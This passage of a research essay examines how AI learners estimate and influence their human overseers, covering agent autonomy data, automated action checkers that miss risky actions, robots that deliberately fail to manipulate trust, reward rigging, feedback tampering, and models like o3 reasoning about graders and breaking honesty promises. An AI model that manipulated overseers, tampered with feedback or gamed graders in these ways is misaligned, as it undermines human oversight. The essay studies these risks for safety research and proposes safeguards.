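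Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work between a user's messages. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each action and instead intervene when something goes wrong, though it notes that they may also be attempting harder tasks.

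An interruption may be better evidence of attention than an approval, because the user has to notice something without being asked. But users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

The same data shows that agents do still ask questions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Among its reasons for stopping, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation, so many of its questions could teach it something. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. It also breaks down Claude's questions by task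 difficulty, not by how long a user has been approving its work, so we can't tell from these figures whether a run of approvals makes an agent ask less.

### Systems that count approval as evidence

The approval figures describe people's behaviour, but for overtrust to sustain itself, the learner must also treat their approval as informative. Some systems come close to this. Hedwig, for example, uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when a coding agent should ask for more input. Salerno and colleagues, who describe Hedwig, advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may come from fatigue. A system that made this mistake with a tired user could ask for input even less often and let more errors through.

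Claude Code's automated check can make a related mistake. The check is a separate model that allows or blocks actions, based partly on evidence that the user authorised them. Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real actions that went further than users wanted, and it allowed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved as covering the action. For example, a request to clean up proposed code changes doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

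Developers also use people's approvals to evaluate AI systems. OpenAI reports that the automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, accepts 99.1% of the actions that reach it. For comparison, OpenAI used requests that people had approved. If some of those people weren't paying attention, agreement with them is weak evidence of good judgment. OpenAI presents this as a measure of usability and tests safety separately on artificial cases with known dangers.

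These systems have the parts of a self-sustaining loop, but none of these results shows a deployed system raising its estimate of a user's reliability because the user keeps agreeing with it.

### Visible failures can end it

An overtrusting learner acts on its beliefs, and bad actions often have consequences that somebody notices. If the family rates every dinner, the app will soon learn from the ratings that Omar approved some bad ones.

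Suppose the app estimates that 99% of the dinners Omar approves are good, when the true figure is 90%. After 20 dinners, two of them bad, the evidence favours the true figure over the app's estimate by about 18 to 1. The estimate could stay near 99% for long only if the app gave new evidence very little weight. Omar would also see from the bad dinners that he should check the proposals. People can lose trust quickly after a failure, as the drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator did, so a single bad week could improve both the app's estimate and Omar's attention.

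Developers can notice failures too. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites evidence that human judges tend to favour replies that match a user's beliefs, which can teach a model to flatter. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. The flattery was obvious enough for the company to act, even if ratings had rewarded it.

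Software is a favourable case because people can run a program and see whether it works. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's output may take much more effort in law, medicine or finance, and suggests that this could slow the growth of trust, which would provide some protection. But if people in those fields came to trust an agent too much, they would have fewer chances to find out.

### When failures stay hidden

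Even in software, some failures leave no trace in the finished work. Wu and colleagues note that an agent can expose secrets by reading a file, even though the code it writes looks normal. A developer who reviews only the code would find nothing wrong and might approve the same kind of action next time.

Other failures are visible to someone but never reach the learner. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judged success from transcripts, using evidence such as passing tests, saved code changes and users explicitly saying the work had succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe what happened afterwards, such as whether anyone used the code. A session could therefore count as a success even if the user said "great, thanks" and discovered a serious bug a week later.

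Training on approval can also hide failures by favouring errors that pass people's checks. Wen and colleagues warn that these outputs can mislead developers too, who often find problems by looking at a few examples. And if people gradually adopt a learner's bias, as in Glickman and Sharot's experiments, its errors may start to look correct to them. Checking the learner's outputs against an independent record of the truth would reveal the problem, but asking the same people again probably wouldn't.

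Observing a failure won't correct the learner's overtrust if the learner blames something other than the overseer. Suppose the family dislikes Thursday's pie. An app that considers Omar almost infallible may conclude that the supermarket sent poor pastry, because that seems more likely than a mistake by Omar. It would need several bad dinners, or one with no other plausible explanation, before it doubted him.

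### Which mistake leaves more evidence?

Distrust eliminates evidence about the overseer, while overtrust produces a lot of evidence that may be mostly worthless. The table compares the two over 100 dinners, using the same rates as before.

| Situation | What the app receives about the overseer | Evidence that its estimate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It distrusts Nadia and never asks her | Nothing | None |
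| It overtrusts Omar, and the family rates the dinners | About 95 approvals, with ratings | 9 or 10 bad dinners that he approved |
| It overtrusts Omar, and nobody rates the dinners | About 95 approvals and 5 refusals | Almost none |

Overtrust is therefore easier to discover than distrust when somebody observes the results and reports them to the learner. But it does harm before it is discovered, since the family has to eat the bad dinners that reveal it. Without such reports, overtrust may be harder to notice, because an engineer will see that Nadia's record is empty, while Omar's contains 95 approvals and looks excellent.

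The app could test its distrust of Nadia by asking her a few more questions, but it would learn little by sending Omar more proposals, because he would accept nearly all of those too.

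## Would a learner that plans ahead try to change its overseer?

So far, the app has chosen questions only for what the answers would reveal, so its effects on Nadia and Omar have been side effects. A learner that plans ahead could predict those effects and choose questions to bring them about.

Suppose the app will ask Nadia about 100 more dinners and earns a point each time she picks the better dish. On close calls, she is right 65% of the time. The app could use the first ten questions as practice, showing her how the family rated similar dishes, which would raise her accuracy to 80%. Even if the practice questions earn no points, this plan yields 90 × 0.8 = 72 points instead of 65. With only 20 dinners left, it would yield 8 points instead of 13, so the app has a reason to train her only if it will keep asking her for long enough.

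Now suppose the app earns a point whenever Nadia approves a dinner. She approves 80% of dinners, but ten terrible ones would lower her standards until she approved 95%. Over 100 dinners, the app would get 85.5 points instead of 80, even if she rejected all ten terrible ones, and the later dinners would be no better than before. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example of a personal assistant that earns reward from satisfaction ratings and learns to make its user easier to satisfy.

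A learner can plan to affect people without manipulating them. Habibian and colleagues' robot chose questions partly for their effect on a person's beliefs, but it was rewarded for making those beliefs accurate.

### A robot that plans around trust

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a robot arm that clears a table with a person. The table holds three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. When the arm reaches for an object, the person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object themselves. The team earns 1 point if the robot moves a bottle, 2 for the can, 3 for the glass, and nothing if the person steps in. The team loses 4 points if the robot drops the can and 9 if it drops the glass, but there is no penalty for dropping a bottle.

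The robot can't observe trust directly, so it estimates trust from whether the person steps in. The researchers fitted their model of trust to data from 222 people online. In the model, trust determines b, the chance of success that the person expects from the robot, and then:

P(person lets the robot continue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−expected points))

expected points = b × points for success − (1 − b) × cost of failure

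This is the standard choice model with β set to 1. The person lets the robot take the glass 14% of the time if b is 60% and 86% of the time if b is 90%. For a bottle, the same change in b raises the rate only from 65% to 71%.

A robot that plans with this model moves the bottles first and leaves the glass until people trust it more. A robot that ignores trust starts with the glass because it is worth the most. In experiments with 201 people online and 20 in a laboratory, the planner's teams earned significantly more points than the other robot's teams. In the laboratory, people stepped in 71% less often when the planner reached for the glass. The robot always succeeded in these experiments, so the trust people developed in it was justified.

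The researchers then simulated a robot that would drop the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try would lose 7.8 points on average, so the person ought to step in. They also allowed the robot to fail on purpose and cut the value of a bottle to 0.3 points. The best plan was to reach for the can first, to test the person's trust. If the person let it continue, the robot inferred that trust was high and deliberately failed with the bottles to make the person more likely to take over the glass. This plan scored −1.36 on average, while a robot that maximised trust scored −1.65.

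The planner makes people rightly cautious about the glass by giving them false evidence about the bottles. This works because the model assumes a person has a single level of trust in everything the robot does, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. The arm also couldn't speak, and a robot that could might warn the person instead. The people in these runs were simulated, so we don't know how real people would react to deliberate failures.

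### If the robot assumes that people do the opposite

Chen and colleagues' robot lowered people's trust in it because they were overestimating it. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) describes a simulated robot that lowers trust even when its advice is good.

The robot and a person search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and recommends whether the person should wear protective gear, which prevents injury but takes time. The person's trust follows a Beta distribution, the same kind that the app used for Nadia's accuracy. It depends on running totals of good and bad experience:

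average trust = good / (good + bad)

A recommendation adds 10 to the good total if it proves right and 20 to the bad total if it proves wrong, because failures affect trust more than successes do. If the totals are 50 and 100, average trust is 50/150, or 0.33. A success raises it to 60/160, or 0.38, and a failure lowers it to 50/170, or 0.29.

The probability that the person follows the robot's recommendation equals their average trust. Guo and colleagues compare two assumptions about what the person does when they don't follow it. Under the *disuse* assumption, the person ignores the robot and decides alone, using an earlier intelligence report. Under the *reverse psychology* assumption, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

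If people do the opposite of what a robot recommends when they distrust it, the robot can use distrust as well as trust. At an average trust of 0.22, it can get the action it prefers 78% of the time by recommending the other action. When its advice proves wrong, trust falls further, which makes the person even more predictable at the next site. A trust level of 0.5 is worst for the robot because its recommendation then has no influence on average. From there, the robot's best plan is to lower trust, because failures change trust faster than successes. As on Nadia's effort curve, a small change from the middle grows, but here the robot chooses the direction of that change.

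Under the disuse assumption, the robot has no reason to lower the person's trust, because it treats its own scan as more accurate than the report. When the researchers had the planner treat the report as accurate, it assigned a higher value to low trust than to high trust, because a person with low trust would decide alone. Whether the robot seeks trust therefore depends on how well it expects the person to judge without it.

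The table shows average scores from simulated missions with an accurate robot and a starting trust of 0.33. The scores are negative because they add up penalties for injuries and delays, so higher is better.

| Robot's assumption about distrustful people | Bonus for gaining trust | Score if they do the opposite | Score if they ignore it | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do the opposite | No | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
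| They do the opposite | Yes | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| They ignore it | No | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |
| They ignore it | Yes | −877 | −713 | 0.48 |

If people do the opposite, the robot scores best by lowering their trust. If they ignore the robot, the same plan scores 98 points less than a plan based on the right assumption, or only 16 points less when trust starts at 0.67. The robot's assumption is fixed, so it can't learn from its mistake.

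The researchers' remedy is a bonus for recommendations that prove right, worth about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing by the last. It recovers about half of the loss when the robot wrongly expects people to do the opposite of what it recommends, but loses 65 points when they really do. Even with the bonus, the robot gives distrustful people bad advice at the last site, where there is no later trust to gain.

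The robot manipulates people only because of what it assumes about them. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes use reverse psychology on each other, but didn't test whether anyone responds to a robot this way.

### Rigging and influence

In both studies, the researchers set the rewards, and people's trust affected only how they worked with the robot. When people's answers also determine the reward, a learner that plans ahead may be able to choose an easier goal for itself.

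*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that limit this. A learning process is *unriggable* if the learner's actions can't change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the learner can discover but not alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't true.

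In one example, a child chooses between becoming a banker, which gives a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor, which gives a reward of 1. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever goal that parent names.

- If the child knows that the parents agree, but not on which career, asking either one reveals a fact. The process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other, the child has a 50% chance of each goal whichever parent they ask. The process is unriggable, but the child can still influence it, because when the parents disagree, the goal depends on which one the child asks.
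- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing the parent. The process is riggable.

Influence can be harmful even without rigging. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance that its goal will be a white victory is still 50%, but it will switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

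The researchers also trained simulated agents on the career problem, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step. An agent that knew its mother would say "banker" still walked over to ask her before collecting the money, because only her answer could settle its goal. An agent that knew both parents would say "doctor" asked neither. Its goal remained an even mixture of banker and doctor, so it collected the money and scored 4.9 by its own measure, although its true score was −0.1. It avoided its parents because it could predict an inconvenient answer, though an engineer might mistake this for distrust.

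The dinner app would have this problem if it adopted the wishes of whichever family member it asked. If Omar is happy with toast, the app would choose to ask him because he is easy to satisfy. The app could avoid this by treating each answer as evidence about what the family already enjoys, much as the robot in the off-switch game treats the human's decision as evidence about a fixed value. It would also need an accurate model of how people form their answers, including how its own messages affect those answers.

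Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers define the goal as whatever the learner would have been told if it had followed a fixed default policy, such as always asking the mother. The learner then gains nothing by persuading her, because the goal depends on the answer she would have given without persuasion. However, the designers have to specify a lot in advance, including what counts as asking. The researchers also warn that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it is almost certainly riggable. This is awkward for developers, who usually want to be able to correct a learner partway through.

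### Asking about actions not taken

Usually, a learner takes an action and then gets a rating for it, so an action that inflates ratings can raise its own rating. Uesato and colleagues' solution is *decoupled approval*. The learner draws two actions independently from its current policy, takes one, and asks the overseer to rate the other. It learns only from that rating.

Suppose the app can send Nadia a plain menu or a flattering one. Her honest ratings would be 1 for the plain menu and 0 for the flattering one, but flattery makes her add 3 to her next rating.

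| | App sends plain menu | App sends flattering menu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia rates the plain menu | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Nadia rates the flattering menu | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

An ordinary learner sees ratings only for the menu it sent. It gets a 1 for the plain menu and a 3 for the flattering one, so it learns to flatter. Under decoupled approval, if each menu is equally likely to be sent, the flattery raises both menus' average ratings by 1.5. The plain menu's average is still 1 point higher, so the app learns to send the plain menu.

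Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where programs collected apples. The positions of movable blocks recorded the feedback, so a program could corrupt it by moving them. Programs trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tampered in 78% of episodes and scored 1.0 on average. Those trained with two versions of decoupled approval tampered in 6% and 12% of episodes and scored 13.7 and 11.9. A program whose feedback did not depend on the blocks scored 14.8 and disturbed them in 6% of episodes. When ordinary reinforcement learning included a penalty for detected tampering, tampering still occurred in 84% of episodes.

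Much of the improvement came from not planning ahead. Decoupled approval maximises approval of only the current action and relies on the overseer to consider the long-term consequences. Programs that also maximised only current approval, but asked the overseer about the action they had taken, tampered in 18% and 26% of episodes.

Decoupled approval would require Nadia, as the overseer, to judge menus that the app never sent and predict their later effects, which is harder than reacting to what happened. The experiments avoided this difficulty by using a neural network trained on the true rewards as the overseer. Most programs trained for about 100 million steps, too many for any person to give feedback on.

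The method also assumes that the action taken changes every rating by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. If the flattering menu convinces Nadia that menus ought to be flattering, it raises its own rating in particular, and the app may still learn to flatter. Persuasion often works like this. The method also removes the app's reason to train Nadia, because the benefits of her better judgment would come only later.

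### Do language models represent their judges?

These studies did not test language models. To plan to change its judge, a language model would need to represent the judge and act on that representation. Recent studies have found evidence of both, but mostly with automated *graders*, which score a model's outputs during training, rather than with human overseers.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined the written reasoning of its o3 model during part of training, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model noted that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one of these tests, the model reasoned about oversight more and more, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. In ordinary use, such reasoning appeared in only about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns.

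In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on beliefs about a grader by changing those beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

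A version from late in o3's training, again without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The late version was mostly following the grader, since a model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The researchers also tried their method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party each time in a test with short programming tasks.

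These experiments show models adapting to their estimates of what a judge rewards. They don't test whether a model also estimates how reliable the judge is, or whether it would try to change the judge. A model can also affect its judges without planning to. Wen and colleagues' models may have done this when training on approval made their wrong answers more convincing.

A model's written reasoning may not reveal whether it is thinking about its judge. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding of internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence than internal signs alone that the model was using the representation.

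Unwritten reasoning also makes it hard to tell whether safety training has worked. In an OpenAI test that tempted o3 to falsify records, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% of responses before safety training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model now behaves well for the right reasons or has only stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

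## What keeps the loop accurate?

A learner's false estimate of an overseer's reliability often persists because the learner decides whom to ask, what to ask and when to stop, and so controls the evidence about the overseer. Most safeguards take away some of that control. Nearly all of them also use up questions that the learner could have used to find out more about what people want.

### Known-answer questions

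Mixing questions with known answers into the overseer's work gives the learner evidence of the overseer's reliability that doesn't depend on the learner's own beliefs. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that the answers to these questions should be certain and that the questions should look like the rest. If the answer is debatable, a careful annotator may miss it as often as a careless one. People may also answer a question differently if it is obviously a test.

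The researchers tried two kinds of test with 90 annotators: ordinary comparisons with clear answers, and tests containing an instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each kind, they compared annotators who passed every test with those who failed at least one. The gap in accuracy on the remaining questions was larger for the ordinary comparisons, so these were better at identifying careful annotators.

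However, the clearest comparisons also tend to be the easiest. The researchers chose the pairs about which a reward model was most confident. Nadia would get about 95% of such questions right but only 65% of those about near-identical soups, so the app would overrate her answers about soup unless it allowed for difficulty. A reward model can also be confidently wrong, so the researchers suggest that experts check the selected pairs.

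Developers could instead pick real questions at random and have experts answer them, which would match the difficulty exactly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many such checks it takes to tell annotators who always answer carefully from those who sometimes guess. On three of four preference datasets, it took 100 to 500 checks per annotator, even on optimistic assumptions, because most of the pairs were close calls. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, experts would have to recheck a few hundred of them, which would remove much of the benefit of using annotators.

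The standard choice model gives a similar result. Suppose the app is testing whether Nadia's β is still 3 or has fallen to 1, with a 5% chance of error either way. It needs about 24 questions with a gap of 1, but about 280 with a gap of 0.2. It therefore takes fewer easy questions to measure β, but they would miss a loss of care that affects only the soups.

A cheaper check is to ask the same person the same question twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* models the result as:

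P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here η is the share of questions the annotator answers carefully, and δ allows for honest changes of mind. If δ is 0.1, someone who is always careful gives the same answer 95% of the time, and someone who is careful on 80% of questions, 86% of the time. In the paper's calculations, repeated questions often did better than the best possible expert check, especially on datasets with many close calls.

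Scoring people on repeated questions assumes that careful people rarely contradict themselves. But under the standard choice model, Nadia would repeat her answer about a pair of soups only 54% of the time, barely more often than someone guessing. Someone who makes the same mistake every time, as Omar does when he picks the dish with the nicer photograph, would also get a perfect score.

Annotators can also adapt to tests. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that when the pool of known-answer questions is small, workers see repeats and flag them. If passing the test earns a bonus, annotators have a reason to do just well enough to pass. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that, as the number of checks grows, pay that rises steadily with the measured score approaches the ideal outcome faster than a bonus for passing does. Going from 50 checks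 to 200 would cut the shortfall to roughly a quarter of its size with rising pay, compared with about 43% with a bonus for passing.

### A budget of 1,000 questions

Suppose a developer can ask one overseer 1,000 questions and makes some of them known-answer questions, chosen at random from the same mixture as the rest. If the overseer is right about 85% of the time, the 95% margin of error with 50 such questions is:

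1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 50) ≈ 0.10

With 200, it is about 0.05. The last two columns of the table show how this affects β̂ if every known-answer question has a gap of 1, and how it affects the value of asking about two curries with a gap of 0.5.

| Known-answer questions | Left for learning | Estimated accuracy | β̂ | Value of the curry question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 75–95% | 1.1–2.9 | 0.05–0.31 bits |
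| 200 | 800 | 80–90% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.08–0.19 bits |

The smaller audit could identify someone who is guessing, but it couldn't reliably distinguish an overseer who is right 85% of the time from one who is right 80%. Tiredness would also be hard to detect. If the developer spreads the 50 known-answer questions evenly, only 10 fall in the last 200, and a measured accuracy of 70% there would have a margin of error of about 28 points. If ten annotators shared the 1,000 questions, each would get only five known-answer questions, with a margin of error of about 31 points.

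### A random share, with reweighting

A learner that chooses its own questions gets a distorted record of its overseer's accuracy. Suppose Nadia oversees an app, and half of the possible questions are easy for her and half are close calls. She gets 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the close calls right, so her overall accuracy is 80%. If the app asks her 90 close calls and 10 easy questions, her raw score will be about 68%.

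*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) corrects this kind of distortion by weighting examples to offset how the learner chose them. In Nadia's case, the app would weight each answer by the inverse of the chance that it would select that question. An answer to an easy question would count nine times as much as an answer to a close call, which would bring her estimated accuracy back to 80%.

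The correction becomes unstable when some questions are very unlikely to be asked. If the app had asked only two easy questions, a single slip on one of them would lower Nadia's estimate by 25 points. Reweighting can't correct for questions that have no chance of being asked. Choosing a fixed share of questions at random, such as 5%, prevents this by giving every question some chance.

Reweighting is better suited to rating the overseer than to training the reward model. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) relays one explanation for why reweighting may not improve a trained model. Fitting the training data too closely makes a model's errors look too small, while favoring hard questions makes them look too large. The two distortions partly cancel, so correcting only one may not help.

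Asking a share of questions at random does more harm when the learner gains more by choosing them. In the experiments in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, random questions gave almost the same quality as actively chosen ones, and the active method took about 20 times as long per round. The exception was Gemma-2B, a small model that sometimes lost much of its general ability during training for harmlessness. With two of the judges, its average score on standard tests fell by 10 and 12 points under random selection but barely changed under active selection. A random share would probably do more harm when a learner knows little about a new user, since choosing questions by information gain clearly beat random questions in Bıyık and colleagues' simulations.

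### Joint estimates that can change

A learner can avoid mistaking a question's difficulty for an overseer's unreliability by estimating both together, as Whitehill and colleagues' model does. Zhao, Zhang and Sukthankar (2014), in *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability*, combined that model with a program that sends the question with the least certain label to the annotator with the highest estimated skill. They tested it on 750 simulated questions with 24 annotators, a third of whom were good. The program labelled almost all the questions correctly after about 3,300 answers, compared with about 5,500 for taking the questions in order and choosing annotators at random.

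These simulated annotators never got tired or improved. To follow changes in real annotators, a learner has to give old evidence less weight, as the drift models do. But if it counts only the latest 50 of 200 known-answer questions, the margin of error goes back up from 5 points to 10.

### A minimum for every annotator

Zhao and colleagues point out that a program that always picks the annotator who looks best will stop evaluating the others. Their simulation partly guarded against this by starting every question with answers from two random annotators, so each annotator gave about 60 answers before the program began to choose.

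A much smaller minimum can prevent most unlucky dismissals. In the earlier example, the app had a 35% chance of permanently dropping Nadia. If it had to ask her at least 20 questions first, the chance would fall below 2%. For ten annotators, this would take 200 questions, some of which would go to people who are guessing.

A minimum at the start doesn't help if someone improves later. Zhao and colleagues also describe a rule that assigns a fixed share of the questions to annotators at random. With a 10% share and five annotators, the favourite would get 920 of 1,000 questions and each of the others would get 20. *From Novice to Expert* (2026) describes a more flexible rule for workers who get better with practice. The rule adds a bonus to each worker's predicted performance, in proportion to 1/√(number of times asked), so workers the program has rarely asked get a larger bonus.

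Occasional questions may not help Nadia if she is already out of practice because the app stopped sending her questions. Testing whether she could recover would take a longer trial in which she had real responsibility.

### "About equal" answers

If Nadia has to choose between near-identical soups, her answer will be close to random. An "about equal" button lets her tell the app that the gap between them is small. If the gap could be either 0.2 or 1, her pressing the button makes 0.2 more likely.

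But the button is also the quickest way through a dull session. If Omar pressed it for nearly every pair and the app discarded ties, the app would base his accuracy score on the few pairs he actually judged. Known-answer questions with large gaps would reveal this, because an attentive person wouldn't call fish pie and plain rice equal. Careful people may also disagree about how similar two dishes must be to count as equal, so the app would have to estimate a threshold for each person. This case for the button comes from the choice model rather than from an experiment.

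### A cost for each question

Penalizing the learner for each question discourages it from wearing out the overseer with questions that reveal little. Freedman and colleagues allow a different penalty for each teacher, so their program can weigh an expensive expert against a cheap but less accurate annotator. The penalty could also rise during a session to account for the overseer getting tired.

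If the app stops asking questions when the next one would yield too little information, it can stop too early if β̂ is wrong in either direction. It should therefore check whether its decision to stop holds for all plausible values of β̂. Suppose a question must yield at least 0.07 bits to be worth asking. With 50 known-answer questions, the curry question could yield 0.05 or 0.31 bits, so it's unclear whether the app should ask it. With 200, it would yield at least 0.08 bits, so the app should ask it.

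The rule shouldn't apply to the audit, because a learner that valued only information about what people want would always drop the questions with known answers.

### Separating the rating from the choice of questions

A developer can have one component rate overseers using only random audits, while another chooses which questions to ask them. The learner's choice of questions then can't affect an overseer's rating, much as decoupled approval stops an action from inflating its own rating.

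The main drawback is wasted evidence, because with 50 audits in 1,000 questions the rating would leave out 95% of the overseer's answers. The rating may also not apply to the questions that the other component chooses. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen when the overseer is an AI.

Suppose an AI judge picks the longer of two replies 10 percentage points too often in casual chat and 10 points too rarely on technical questions. In a calibration test with equal numbers of casual and technical comparisons, the errors cancel and the judge looks unbiased. If the learner then chooses 80% of its comparisons from casual chat, the judge will pick the longer reply 6 points too often on average.

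Du and colleagues therefore estimate the judge's bias and people's preferences together, using some trusted human answers to tell them apart. Their method also allows for the bias when it chooses comparisons. In a simple case with one unknown preference and one unknown bias, the useful information in a set of comparisons is:

A − C²/D

A is the information the comparisons would give about the preference if the bias were known, D is the information they would give about the bias if the preference were known, and C measures how much the effects of the two overlap. If A and D are both 1 and C is 0.9, only 0.19 of the information about the preference remains when the bias is also unknown. A learner that ignores this overlap may choose comparisons that seem very informative but mostly reflect the judge's bias.

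In tests on existing chatbot comparisons with 17 AI judges, the method reduced the estimated loss from acting on the learned preferences by 29.1%, compared with a similar method that ignored bias when choosing. But it needs past data to learn what form the bias takes, and if it learns this incorrectly, it can perform worse than the simpler method. Developers could combine the two approaches by keeping a separate random audit but continually drawing its questions from both the full range and those the learner is currently asking.

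### Dividing judgments between people and AI

If human answers are scarce, a developer can save them for the comparisons where they help most and let an AI judge the rest. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a routing method by Miranda and colleagues (2025) that predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and AI annotations, then uses the predictions to decide which comparisons people should judge. Miranda and colleagues tested the resulting reward models, including on selecting the best of several replies, but left open whether the gains would carry over to training a language model. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study the related problem of dividing a fixed budget between collecting true labels and asking people which AI outputs they prefer.

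Human checking can be effective even when it covers only a small share of the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a project in which people fully verified fewer than 500,000 comparisons, and an automatic process used these to select tens of millions more. Adding 12 million unselected comparisons to the initial set barely helped. Training on 290,000 selected ones produced a small reward model that beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large.

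In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied routing with real people. The task was to fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid judgments that agreed with the majority. When confidence was 62% or lower, people's majority verdict replaced the AI's.

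| Who judged | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, by majority | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people judging low-confidence sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The AI was more accurate than people overall, but people were more accurate on the sentences where it was unsure. People did worse on those sentences than on the full set, so a developer who rated them only on the cases they received would underrate them.

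These figures also imply that routing missed more than half of the AI's errors. Of about 236 errors, about 125 were on sentences the AI was confident about, which people never saw. A random audit of the confident cases would be needed to find such errors and to show whether the AI's confidence was still trustworthy.

### Which kinds of help cause over-reliance

Jain and colleagues also tested nine ways of showing people the AI's work, each on a separate group, and had another group work without help. They counted it as over-reliance if people with help made more mistakes than people without it on sentences the AI had got wrong.

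Showing people the AI's verdict with either its reasoning and evidence or a confidence score caused over-reliance. Showing the verdict alone had no significant effect on over-reliance. With the verdict, reasoning and evidence, people were right on 86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% without help. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than without help, so their overall accuracy didn't reliably improve.

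Only search results with selected quotations raised overall accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual judgments. This kind of assistance improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong. Neither search results without selected quotations nor two opposing AI arguments made a significant difference.

The effects changed as people gained experience. By a later round, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The quotations no longer helped, and a display that included the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than having no help. Practice may therefore explain some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% in the table, especially since routing without any help reached 90.3% in the later round.

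A developer who tests a display only once could therefore keep using it after it starts to do harm. The result is also encouraging for human oversight, because people got better at the task while doing it.

### Displays that help people judge a machine

The overseer's trust in the learner also needs to be accurate. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 publications on ways to improve trust calibration. In several experiments, people judged systems more accurately when they saw how confident the system was or received updates on its reliability. Displays that updated worked better than fixed ones. In one experiment, cues shown only when people relied too much or too little on the system worked better than continuous information.

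These displays have drawbacks. In some experiments, information about uncertainty increased people's workload, and unreliable cues led to overtrust. The evidence on explanations and performance feedback was mixed. Training people beforehand improved calibration in individual studies, as did making them assess the system critically.

The survey's favourable results for confidence displays seem to conflict with Jain and colleagues' findings, possibly because they tested sentences on which the AI was unsure and people usually did better. People should have ignored the AI's verdict when its confidence score was low, but seeing the two together still swayed them.

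The survey also found that most studies checked only whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. People could pass this test while trusting both far too much. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies, and few experiments used experts, so it is unclear how well these displays would work for professional annotators.

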